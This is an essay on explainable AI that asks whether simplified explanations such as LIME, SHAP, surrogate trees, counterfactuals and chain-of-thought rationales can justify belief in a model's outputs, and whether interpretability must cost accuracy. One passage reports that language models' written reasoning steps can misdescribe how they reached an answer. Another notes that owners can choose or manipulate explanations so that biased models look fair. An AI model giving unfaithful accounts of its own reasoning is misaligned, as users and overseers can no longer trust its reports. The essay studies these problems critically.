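# Can simplified explanations justify belief in AI outputs, and must explainability cost accuracy?

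## What would it take for an explanation to justify believing an AI output?

Explainable artificial intelligence studies methods that help people understand why an AI system produced a given output. The demand for it comes mostly from machine learning, where developers fit a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Such a model may depend on millions of interacting values. An explanation of one of its outputs is nearly always far shorter, such as a short list of symptoms, some highlighted words, or a few sentences of reasons. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an explanation so much simpler than the computation can give anyone good reason to believe the output, and about whether people who want a model they can follow must accept a less accurate one.

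In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrate the idea with a doctor. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME, the explanation method they introduced, picks out three findings from the patient's history. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can check these findings against her prior medical knowledge and accept or reject the prediction.

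### Four beliefs an explanation might support

Suppose the doctor reads the three findings and becomes more confident in the diagnosis. Whether she should depends on what the findings are supposed to be evidence for. There are at least four candidates:

- The diagnosis is true: the patient has flu.
- The system is reliable on cases like this one.
- The system really used these findings to arrive at its prediction.
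- Acting on the prediction is fair to the patient.

Each of these can hold where another fails. The system may have used the findings and still be wrong about the flu. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the process behind an incorrect output. Conversely, an explanation can fit most of a system's outputs and still be false about how the system works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses models that predict whether a person will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a second model built to imitate one of these could match its predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested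 because they are black, even though the original model did not use race.

Reliability is a separate matter, and test scores can be misleading about it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to sort internet newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts kept out of the training data. LIME showed that its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation gave users a reason not to trust the classifier on posts from elsewhere, although they would have trusted it if they had seen only the score.

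What counts as a case "like this one" can also change once people start using the system. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively. If a hospital had then used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients would have received less of the care that kept their risk low. Yet an explanation that cited asthma as a reason for a patient's lower predicted risk would have matched both the model and the data.

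Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that an explanation of a single decision gives no evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy. LIME's inventors anticipated part of this problem. They distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and to help people judge whether to trust a model, they propose showing them explanations of several representative predictions.

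As for fairness, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites a well-known case in which developers used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Even if a system predicts costs accurately and a faithful explanation lists the factors behind each prediction, the system can still pass over patients who need more care than past spending on them reflects.

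### Black boxes and the accounts people give of them

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin says this can happen because the model is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, seems to be a black box only because of secrecy. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin infers from its documentation that people could follow the calculation if the company published it.

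Opacity also varies from person to person. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating a system as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements of it that matter for their purposes. A bank teller who enters data into a loan-scoring system needs to know what the fields mean and which output to pass on, while an engineer repairing the system needs to know about its internal variables. By the same reasoning, three findings might be enough for the doctor but useless to a software auditor.

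One of the three main ways to get an account of what a model does is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterward without changing the model. The display of three flu findings is one example. Another is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. In Huang and Grote's example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Many post-hoc methods fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one either near a single input or across all inputs. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Lipton observes that human explanations are post-hoc in much the same sense, since people give reasons for their decisions without revealing how their brains work.

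People can follow an inherently interpretable model directly, so it needs no second method to explain it. Rudin's example consists entirely of rules that predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and predict no arrest for everyone else. But a model's form does not guarantee that people can follow it. Lipton suggests asking whether a person could work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time, and he notes that a very deep decision tree or a linear model with a great many variables might do worse on that test than a compact neural network.

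Large language models can also give a written rationale, meaning reasons or reasoning steps that the model produces alongside its answer. A chatbot asked about the flu patient might write that sneezing and headache fit a viral infection, that the lack of fatigue counts against flu, and that flu is still the most likely diagnosis. When the model generates the steps before the answer, which is called chain of thought, it also uses them to compute the answer, and this often improves it. The steps can still describe that computation incorrectly. Lack and colleagues cite several studies in which they did, and add that users often see only a summary of the steps, sometimes written by a smaller model.

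### Explaining an output and justifying belief in it

An explanation of an output describes how it arose, while a justification for believing it gives a reason to think it is true. If the flu patient also has a positive laboratory test, the test gives the doctor an excellent reason to believe the diagnosis but doesn't explain how the system reached it. An explanation can also fail to provide justification. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had come to depend on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. Someone who learned this would understand the network's outputs much better but have less reason to believe them.

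The AI literature has long drawn this distinction, though not always cleanly. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was actually made. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), many early expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists, explained themselves by stating the relevant rules in words. Developers found this inadequate and began to supply arguments for the conclusions, and researchers argued that users adopted the systems more readily as a result. The same review warns that such arguments can become persuasion. That seems right, since we would expect users to adopt a system more readily whether its arguments were good or merely convincing.

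The three findings justify the doctor's belief only if something connects them with the truth of the diagnosis. The connection may be purely medical. Sneezing and headache are some evidence of flu, whatever the system did with them. If the doctor relies only on that evidence, the display has just directed her attention to it, and the display's fidelity to the system hardly matters. Or she may reason that the system's diagnosis deserves weight because the system responded to medically relevant findings. Fidelity then matters a great deal, because her argument fails if the system responded to something else.

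This section concerns epistemic justification, which makes a belief reasonable to hold, not merely held or true. Huang and Grote distinguish it from the moral justification of a decision. They treat the reliability of the output as an epistemic matter, and fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected as moral ones. They suggest that moral justification requires epistemic justification, since decisions based on unreliable outputs will almost inevitably fail to be fair or legitimate. The health-cost case shows that belief in an output can be epistemically justified even when a decision based on it is not morally justified. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn that explanations can also lead to "fairwashing", where an explanation makes an unfair system look fair because it has to leave things out.

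Philosophers also disagree about what a justified belief requires of the believer. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what lies within the believer's own perspective, which many of them take to mean reasons she could find by reflection and so could state. Reliabilists, following a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not she can say why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the process must yield true beliefs much more than half the time, though not necessarily always. In the standard objection, from Laurence BonJour, a man called Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. He finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York, yet most people hesitate to call his belief justified.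 People who can sort male chicks from female ones without knowing how they do it seem to support reliabilism, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* notes that some philosophers credit them with knowledge but deny that their beliefs are justified. If a doctor uses an accurate but opaque AI system, reliabilism seems to make an explanation optional. Internalism does not strictly require one either, because a published error rate is also a reason she can state.

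### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether the doctor ought to believe the output is a separate question from what she does with it. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and writers on AI use the word loosely. Lipton finds that they use it to mean confidence that a model will perform well, comfort with a model one understands, or willingness to hand over control. He points out that willingness to hand over control should depend on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. People lose nothing by handing over control to a model that errs only where they would too, but they have a reason to keep supervising one that errs on cases they get right.

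Relying on an output means acting on it, and what people say about their reliance is a poor guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system and how often they used its explanations in their final decisions was only 0.26. The ratings therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in how often participants used the explanations. This evidence is indirect, because using an explanation is not quite the same as accepting the advice that comes with it, but it is a reason to treat questionnaires about trust with caution.

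Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. A doctor who accepts every output of a system that is right nine times in ten never underrelies, but she overrelies on all its mistakes. So if people accept more outputs after explanations are added, that does not show that the explanations helped. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

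Calibration is the match between how confident people are in an output and how likely it is to be correct. If the doctor feels 90% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses, she is well calibrated when about ninety of them are right and overconfident when only seventy are. Explanations can make calibration worse. *Trust in AI* (2022) cites experiments in which people gave transparent models more autonomy than black boxes even when the transparent models performed worse.

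### Why the two questions belong together

If a short explanation can give the doctor good reason to believe an opaque model, the hospital can keep whichever model is most accurate and attach explanations to it. If it cannot, anyone who wants reasons has to look for a model that people can follow, and then it matters a great deal whether such a model is as accurate.

Rudin argues for using interpretable models rather than explaining black boxes, and she makes two claims. The first is that explanations of black boxes cannot have perfect fidelity, because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. The second is that it is a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful variables, such as a table of patients' ages and test results. The two claims are independent. Even if every simplified explanation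 is partly wrong, some may be good enough to support a belief, much as engineers rely on Newtonian physics within its limits. An accurate interpretable model would usually still need a simplified explanation, because, as Mattioli and colleagues point out, a complete explanation of even such a model would usually be too much for a person to understand.

An opaque model may also be worth keeping without any explanation. Lack and colleagues recount an argument by the philosopher Alex John London, who compares AI systems with drugs. Doctors prescribe a drug because good clinical studies show that it works for a specified group of patients, even when they do not know how it works. If the same kind of evidence is enough for AI, the doctor can believe the flu diagnosis without seeing any findings, though she would still not know which findings the system used or whether acting on its output is fair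 to her patient.

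## How is an AI system simplified into an explanation, and what is lost?

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will recover. It outputs 1 (recovery) if the patient takes exactly one of two drugs, A and B, and 0 (no recovery) if the patient takes neither or both. The model might be a neural network with millions of weights, but it has only four possible inputs, so anyone can check an explanation of it against its actual predictions.

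A doctor wants to know whether adding drug A helps. In the model's predictions, the answer depends on whether the patient already takes drug B. Adding A changes the prediction from 0 to 1 for a patient on no drugs, but from 1 to 0 for a patient already on B. Four common kinds of explanation treat this pattern differently.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

LIME, the method behind the doctor's three flu findings, builds a surrogate for a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues set out the procedure roughly as follows:

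1. Describe the input in terms of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a post or patches of an image, even if the model itself works with something less readable.
2. Create variants of the input by removing parts at random, and run the model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, to the complex model's outputs on these variants.

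Formally, LIME looks for the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the complex model, x is the input and πₓ is the weighting by closeness to x. The first term measures infidelity. For each variant z, with z′ as its description in recognisable parts, LIME squares the difference between f(z) and g(z′), multiplies it by the weight πₓ(z), and adds up the results. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity, and might be the depth of a decision tree or the number of parts with non-zero weights. In their text experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues simply ruled out any explanation with more than a fixed number of words.

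If the variants for the two-drug model are all four combinations of drugs, weighted equally, the average prediction is 0.5 whether or not patients take A, and the same holds for B. The best linear surrogate therefore gives both drugs a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 for everyone. Adding or removing either drug alone always reverses the model's prediction, but a reader of the surrogate could easily conclude that neither drug matters.

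Weighting cases by closeness gives a different answer. If the patient is on A alone, and a case's weight is halved for each drug that differs from this patient's treatment, the best surrogate gives A a weight of +1/3 and B a weight of −1/3. These signs are right for this patient, since either stopping A or adding B would change the prediction to 0. They are wrong for a patient on B alone, for whom the surrogate predicts about 0.11 and the model predicts 1. Whoever runs the method chooses how local the explanation should be, and that choice determines whether the doctor reads that neither drug matters or that A helps and B harms.

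Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits the model and showing this to the user. In the drug example, zero weights with a good fit would mean that the drugs make no difference, while zero weights with a fit no better than always answering 0.5 would mean that the linear surrogate has missed the pattern. They also note that the choice of parts can rule out a good explanation. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of image patches can't explain why, because the tint is in all of them.

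### Shapley values: dividing a prediction among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which treats the features of an input as the players and the prediction as the payoff. SHAP starts from the average prediction over some background group of cases. It then fixes the patient's features one at a time and records how much each one moves the expected prediction. The order usually matters, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. For a model with n features, the value of feature i is

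φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and s is the number of features in S. In the usual implementation, v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S keep the patient's values and the remaining features vary as they do in the background group.

If all four combinations are equally common in the background data, the average prediction is 0.5. For the patient on A alone, fixing only the fact that the patient takes A leaves the average at 0.5, as does fixing only the fact that the patient does not take B. Fixing both raises it to 1. Each feature therefore adds nothing when fixed first and 0.5 when fixed second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, +0.25. For a patient on both drugs, the prediction is 0 and each feature gets −0.25.

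These numbers are easy to misread. The +0.25 for B comes from the patient not taking B, and adding B would reverse the prediction, but someone who sees "drug B: +0.25" on a chart may think that B helps. For the patient on both drugs, the model predicts recovery only if the patient stops exactly one, but a reader might take the two negative values as a reason to stop both.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores of this kind that satisfy three conditions. The scores and the starting average must add up to the prediction. A feature missing from the simplified input must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination of the other features, that feature's score must not fall. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values under one weighting of the variants, but that its usual settings violate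 at least one of these conditions.

That uniqueness is narrower than it sounds. *A Unified Approach* proves it for a given v, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that the choice of v remains open and affects the result. The two-drug model shows how much. Suppose the background is a single patient on no drugs instead of all four combinations:

| Drugs the patient takes | Prediction | Values for A and B, background of all four cases | Values for A and B, background of no drugs |
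|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 |
| A only | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | +1, 0 |
| B only | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | 0, +1 |
| Both | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

Both sets of values are correct. But with the no-drug background, both drugs score zero for a patient taking them, even though stopping either one would change the prediction.

### A distilled tree and a counterfactual

Developers distil a complex model by training a simple one on its predictions rather than on the patients' actual outcomes. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the simple model a global surrogate and the models LIME produces local surrogates.

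A two-level decision tree, which splits patients by whether they take A and then by whether they take B, reproduces the two-drug model exactly. A one-level tree gets two of the four cases wrong, whichever drug it uses. The doctor can read the answer she wanted from the two-level tree. Adding A changes the prediction to recovery for patients who are not on B, and to no recovery for patients who are.

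Even this tree doesn't show how the network computes its output. The network might count the drugs and check whether the total is one, or it might check for "A without B" and "B without A" separately. The tree fits either process, so finding out which one the network uses requires examining its internal workings. Fleisher notes that surrogates use a very different algorithm from the original model, which is one reason critics call them rationalisations.

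Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, consider using counterfactual explanations, like the one about the loan applicant's income, to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different decision in future. For the patient on A alone, either of two equally small changes would reverse the prediction. The model would have predicted no recovery if the patient had also taken B, or if the patient had not taken A. Both statements are true of the model, but each covers only one other case. A reader who put them together might expect both changes to be worse still, but the patient would then be on B alone, and the model would predict recovery.

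None of the four explanations supports the claim that drug A helps patients. They describe the model, which may have learned its pattern from records in which doctors gave both drugs mainly to the sickest people. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk had a similar problem, and a more exact explanation would not have fixed it.

### Why a much shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere

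The two-level tree can be exact because the model's behaviour has a short description. If a model's behaviour has no short description, any explanation much shorter than the model must disagree with it on some input.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a model f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the model's output for every possible input. If a program shorter than K(f) computes an explanation g that also gives an output for every input, then g must disagree with f on at least one input. Otherwise, that program would also compute f, which is impossible because no program shorter than K(f) can do so.

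If an explanation is a diagram or a few English sentences instead of a program, a computer would need an interpreter for it, with some fixed length c. The argument then works only if the explanation is more than c bits shorter than K(f). Rao (2025) presents this as the "complexity gap theorem" in *The Limits of AI Explainability*.

The theorem concerns the shortest description of what a model does, which can be far shorter than the list of the model's weights. A network with millions of weights could compute the two-drug rule, and a single sentence would then explain its behaviour perfectly. No general procedure can calculate K(f), the length of that shortest description, so developers usually cannot work out how short an explanation of a particular network can be before it must be wrong for some inputs. The theorem applies only to explanations that give an output for every input. A counterfactual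 leaves out most inputs, so it can be very short and entirely true.

### How large is the gap?

Proving that a disagreement exists does not show how many disagreements there are or how bad they are. Rao offers several results on this, some of them weaker than claimed.

The most general result is that the largest error of a too-simple explanation is at least as big as the smallest possible difference between a correct output and some other output. If the model answers yes or no, the explanation must get at least one answer wrong. If the model outputs a probability, this minimum error could be too small to matter.

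Rao's most pessimistic result is about functions with no pattern. Suppose coin tosses decide the answer for each of the roughly one million combinations of 20 yes-or-no features. Almost certainly, every explanation below a certain length will disagree with this function on at least a quarter of the combinations. Rao states this for explanations almost as long as the full list of answers, but the proof supports it only up to about 18% of that length, or some 189,000 bits. It is false for much longer explanations, since one that listed 60% of the answers and gave the more common remaining answer for all the others would be wrong on at most about 20% of the combinations. Still, 189,000 bits is far more than a doctor would want to read. The better reason not to worry too much about this result is that a useful model has learned patterns in its data, unlike a function decided by coin tosses.

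Rao also considers functions whose output cannot change faster than some rate L as the inputs change. One way to describe such a function is to divide the input space into a grid and give one value per cell. The number of cells needed grows roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ, where δ is the allowed error and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the allowed error multiplies the number of cells by 1,024. Rao takes this as evidence that models with many features are very hard to explain, but the calculation gives only an upper bound on the length of the description needed. A weighted sum of ten features also changes at a limited rate, and eleven numbers describe it exactly. The same example shows that Rao's minimum error for short explanations cannot hold for every function of this kind. The hardest of these functions do seem to need enormous descriptions.

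Two of the results are more encouraging. If the data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface within a space of 1,000 features, the exponent is ten instead of 1,000. Rao also argues that an explanation of a model's behaviour near one input can be very short. But the proof holds only for neighbourhoods so small that the output hardly changes within them, so a single number is a good enough approximation. "The predicted chance of recovery is about 70% for patients like this one" might be accurate, but the doctor would not learn from it which features matter.

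Even given these results, the disagreements could still be rare or harmless. For example, a model with 20 yes-or-no features might follow the two-drug rule except on 100 arbitrary combinations. An exact description has to list the exceptions, which takes roughly 1,500 extra bits, but the plain rule is wrong on only about one combination in 10,000. Rao nevertheless concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The proof shows that some error remains when a model is too complex for people to grasp. But to show that the error is more than negligible, it relies on the general bound above, which does not grow as models become more complex.

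An explanation's rare errors can become common when the inputs change. Li (2026), in the preprint *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives a lower bound on the resulting loss. Suppose that predictions based on an explanation have an average loss within ε of predictions based on the true pattern on the usual cases, but a loss higher by δ on some particular group of cases. If a share λ of the cases now comes from that group and the rest are drawn as before, the explanation's extra loss is at least λδ − ε. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this bound reaches 0.09 when λ is one fifth. Li describes a small shift as enough to expose the error, which is true if any extra loss counts, but a serious loss may take a substantial shift. Li compares explanations with the true pattern in the data, but the same algebra works for comparing them with a model.

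### What attribution scores cannot establish

LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each feature a score. People often use these scores to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked when such predictions are warranted.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

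The theorem treats the user as someone running a statistical test. The user sees the scores for one input and must use them to decide, for example, whether the model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near that input. For a sufficiently rich class of models, no way of reading the scores can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing, because the scores also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the input. Two models can behave in opposite ways near the input and still have identical scores if they differ elsewhere in a way that makes the scores match.

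So a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. The patient on both drugs, whose scores are both zero against a no-drug background, illustrates the second point, although the two-drug model is too simple for the theorem to apply. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of efficacy that compares survival between groups of patients.

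The theorem assumes that the features can take many values near the input, that some of the baseline lies outside this neighbourhood, and that the class of models can represent a wide range of functions made of straight-line pieces, as ordinary neural networks can. It does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It is also a worst-case result, so the scores for a particular trained network might still be informative. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods could also fail on average, in a mathematical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets.

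They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. The doctor could run the two-drug model on her patient's record with and without A. Those two runs would show whether adding A changes the prediction, which neither set of Shapley values would show.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that linear attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. For the two drugs, a score for the pair would at least show that the combination is what matters, but not what the rule is.

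### Different methods, different explanations

If all explanation methods measured the same thing correctly, their results would match. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested how often this happens. They applied six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four datasets, and compared each method's top-ranked features, their order and their signs.

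The methods disagreed a lot, but the amount varied. On a dataset that described each criminal defendant by only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same positions. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

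The methods can disagree even when they all work correctly. A method based on sensitivity to tiny changes and one that compares the input with a background measure different things, just as the two columns of Shapley values do. But people who use the scores usually want to know which features mattered most, and the methods give conflicting results. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often run into such conflicts. In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed participants either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

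The networks in these experiments were small by today's standards, but explanation methods still involve the choices that led to the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and letting developers adjust the amount of disagreement. This might spare users some confusion, but it would not show that the explanations were right, since two methods can agree and both miss the same pattern.

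Even a single explanation method can give different results for equally accurate models. Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a simple formula with four features, trained several kinds of model to predict them with low error, and calculated Shapley values for each model. In the formula, the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than the number of missed payments, with values of 25 and 24. One neural network reversed the order, with values of 22.6 and 25.4. Each set of values may describe its own model correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat any one set as a description of what determines credit scores.

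One model can also have several good explanations. A tree that first divides patients by B reproduces the two-drug model as exactly as the tree that starts with A, although a reader might think the first division is the most important. The philosopher Boris Babic makes this lack of uniqueness a central objection to post-hoc explanation. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, he compares such an explanation to a clerk's report that a judge denied parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt.

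Li proposes combining a set of explanations that perform about equally well and having a large language model write them in ordinary sentences. Unlike a list of scores, sentences can express conditions such as "A helps only without B". However, Li uses "fidelity" to mean closeness to the true pattern in the data. The doctor might learn a good deal about recovery from a set with high fidelity in this sense, but the set might not be faithful to the model whose prediction she has to judge.

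When several explanations are available, someone with an interest in the outcome can choose the one that looks best. The owner of a biased model could pick a background or a method that gives a sensitive feature a low score, and still calculate every number correctly. Owners can also design models whose explanations look acceptable when the models are not. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated this way. A reassuring explanation is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from the party that wants the model approved, unless someone else can choose the method and run the model independently.

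## Does abstraction make an explanation a worse reason for belief, or a better one?

An explanation much shorter than the model will usually be wrong about the model in some cases. Rudin thinks this disqualifies explanations of black boxes in high-stakes decisions. She argues that if a surrogate is wrong about the model in 10% of cases, people cannot trust its explanations, and so cannot trust the model either.

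People rely on simplified accounts all the time, and some are more useful because they are simplified. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Tube map, which leaves out much detail and draws the tunnels as straight lines when hardly any of them are. Leaving out detail while keeping a pattern is abstraction. The straight lines are an idealisation, something drawn falsely on purpose to help people understand. Passengers would find a map of the real tunnels harder to use. The dispute is over whether explanations of AI outputs simplify in this helpful way or just mislead.

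### The rationalisation objection

Boris Babic and three colleagues criticized post-hoc explanations more harshly than Rudin did, in the journal *Science* in 2021. Fleisher quotes their claim that the reasons such explanations offer "are not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions". Babic and his colleagues say the explanations give readers a false impression that they understand the system, which they call "ersatz understanding".

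A person who rationalises gives respectable reasons for a choice she made on other grounds. Fleisher therefore calls this worry the rationalisation objection, and he reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

1. The surrogate reaches its predictions by a different calculation from the original model's.
2. The surrogate is not perfectly faithful, so its predictions sometimes differ from the model's.
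3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not give a significant degree of understanding.

The conclusion is that such explanations do not give a significant degree of understanding. This is more modest than Babic and his colleagues' claim, because it allows that people might understand the system a little. Fleisher thinks the modest version is the stronger objection, because its premises are easier to defend and, if it succeeds, the explanations still fail to do their job.

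Surrogates calculate differently from the model and sometimes disagree with it. LIME, for example, fits a weighted sum to a network that does not compute one. Rudin points out that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the model unnecessary. The argument therefore depends on whether these two facts make understanding unlikely.

The disagreements that Rudin counts are the easier problem, because the doctor can compare the surrogate's prediction with the model's for any patient and ignore the explanation if they differ. But when the predictions match, she cannot tell whether the surrogate reached its prediction for the same reasons as the model. In Rudin's example, a surrogate cites race although the model uses only age and criminal history. Such a surrogate might match most of the model's predictions and still give the wrong reason each time, so a 90% agreement rate does not mean that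 90% of the explanations are right.

### Useful falsehoods in science

Fleisher denies the third premise. Scientific models also work differently from the things they represent and make some wrong predictions, yet scientists learn a lot from them. On his account, someone understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information, for example to work out what would have happened in different circumstances. She can do this even if the explanation is partly false.

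His main example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, and no real molecules are like that. The van der Waals equation corrects for both falsehoods:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a reflects the attraction between the molecules, and b the space they occupy. For carbon dioxide at 27 °C and atmospheric pressure, the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other. For one mole of the gas (about 44 grams) squeezed into half a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law predicts about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. Students who learn only the ideal gas law still gain some understanding of gases.

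Some idealisations are much further from the truth. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for those that have not. To explain how this could have evolved, biologists use a game in which pairs of bats repeatedly choose whether to share, and bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Biologists know that population size and sexual reproduction affect how real bats evolve, but leave them out so that the effect of returning favours is easier to see.

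Fleisher gives three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation and not just a mistake, and he argues that LIME has all of them:

- **It simplifies.** LIME replaces the network with a weighted sum that a person could work out with pen and paper.
- **It flags what makes no important difference.** The ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, which tells physicists that they can ignore it. LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that did not matter to the classification.
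- **It focuses on one causal pattern.** LIME looks only at inputs close to the original one. A loan applicant probably wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have helped, and not what would have happened if all her debts had been completely different.

These signs are evidence but not proof, since anyone can write a simple model that is obviously false. They count in favour of a model that also predicts well and passes the other usual tests of a scientific theory.

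The two-drug model, which predicts recovery for patients who take exactly one of two drugs, shows why the extra tests matter. LIME can give both drugs zero weight, and these zeros look exactly like flags even though they miss the pattern. A reader can distinguish the two kinds of zero only by checking the surrogate's fit.

Fleisher admits that many explanations in current use may not be well supported, because different methods disagree and people can manipulate some of them. He claims that nothing about post-hoc explanation prevents it from giving real understanding. That claim seems correct but fairly weak, because it gives the doctor no reason to think that the explanation on her screen is a good one.

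### Who knows where the explanation fails?

Physicists know that the ideal gas law works at low pressure and high temperature, and they can use a more accurate equation to calculate how wrong it is elsewhere. Sullivan says the law succeeds mainly because its audience knows enough physics to see where the idealisations are. But many people who receive explanations of AI outputs know very little about how the systems work.

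Suppose a surrogate disagrees with a model on 100 of 1,000 patients. If the doctor knows that all 100 are among the 150 patients who take two particular drugs, she can rely on the surrogate to match the model for everyone else. If she knows only that the surrogate matches the model about 90% of the time, she might use it to predict the model's output for a patient on both drugs, even though it is wrong for two-thirds of those patients. Physicists would be in a similar position if they knew that the gas law usually worked but not that its accuracy depends on pressure.

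LIME's estimate of how well its surrogate fits the model helps, but it is an average over artificial variants of the patient's record, so the doctor cannot tell from it which changes to the record the surrogate gets wrong.

In one way, AI explanations should be easier to check than scientific models. Anyone with access to an AI model can run it on thousands of new inputs and record where the surrogate disagrees, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of vampire bats. A developer could print the results next to each explanation. So if people don't know where a surrogate fails, that is a fault in how they currently use surrogates, and they could often fix it. But a loan applicant who cannot run the model has to trust someone else's results.

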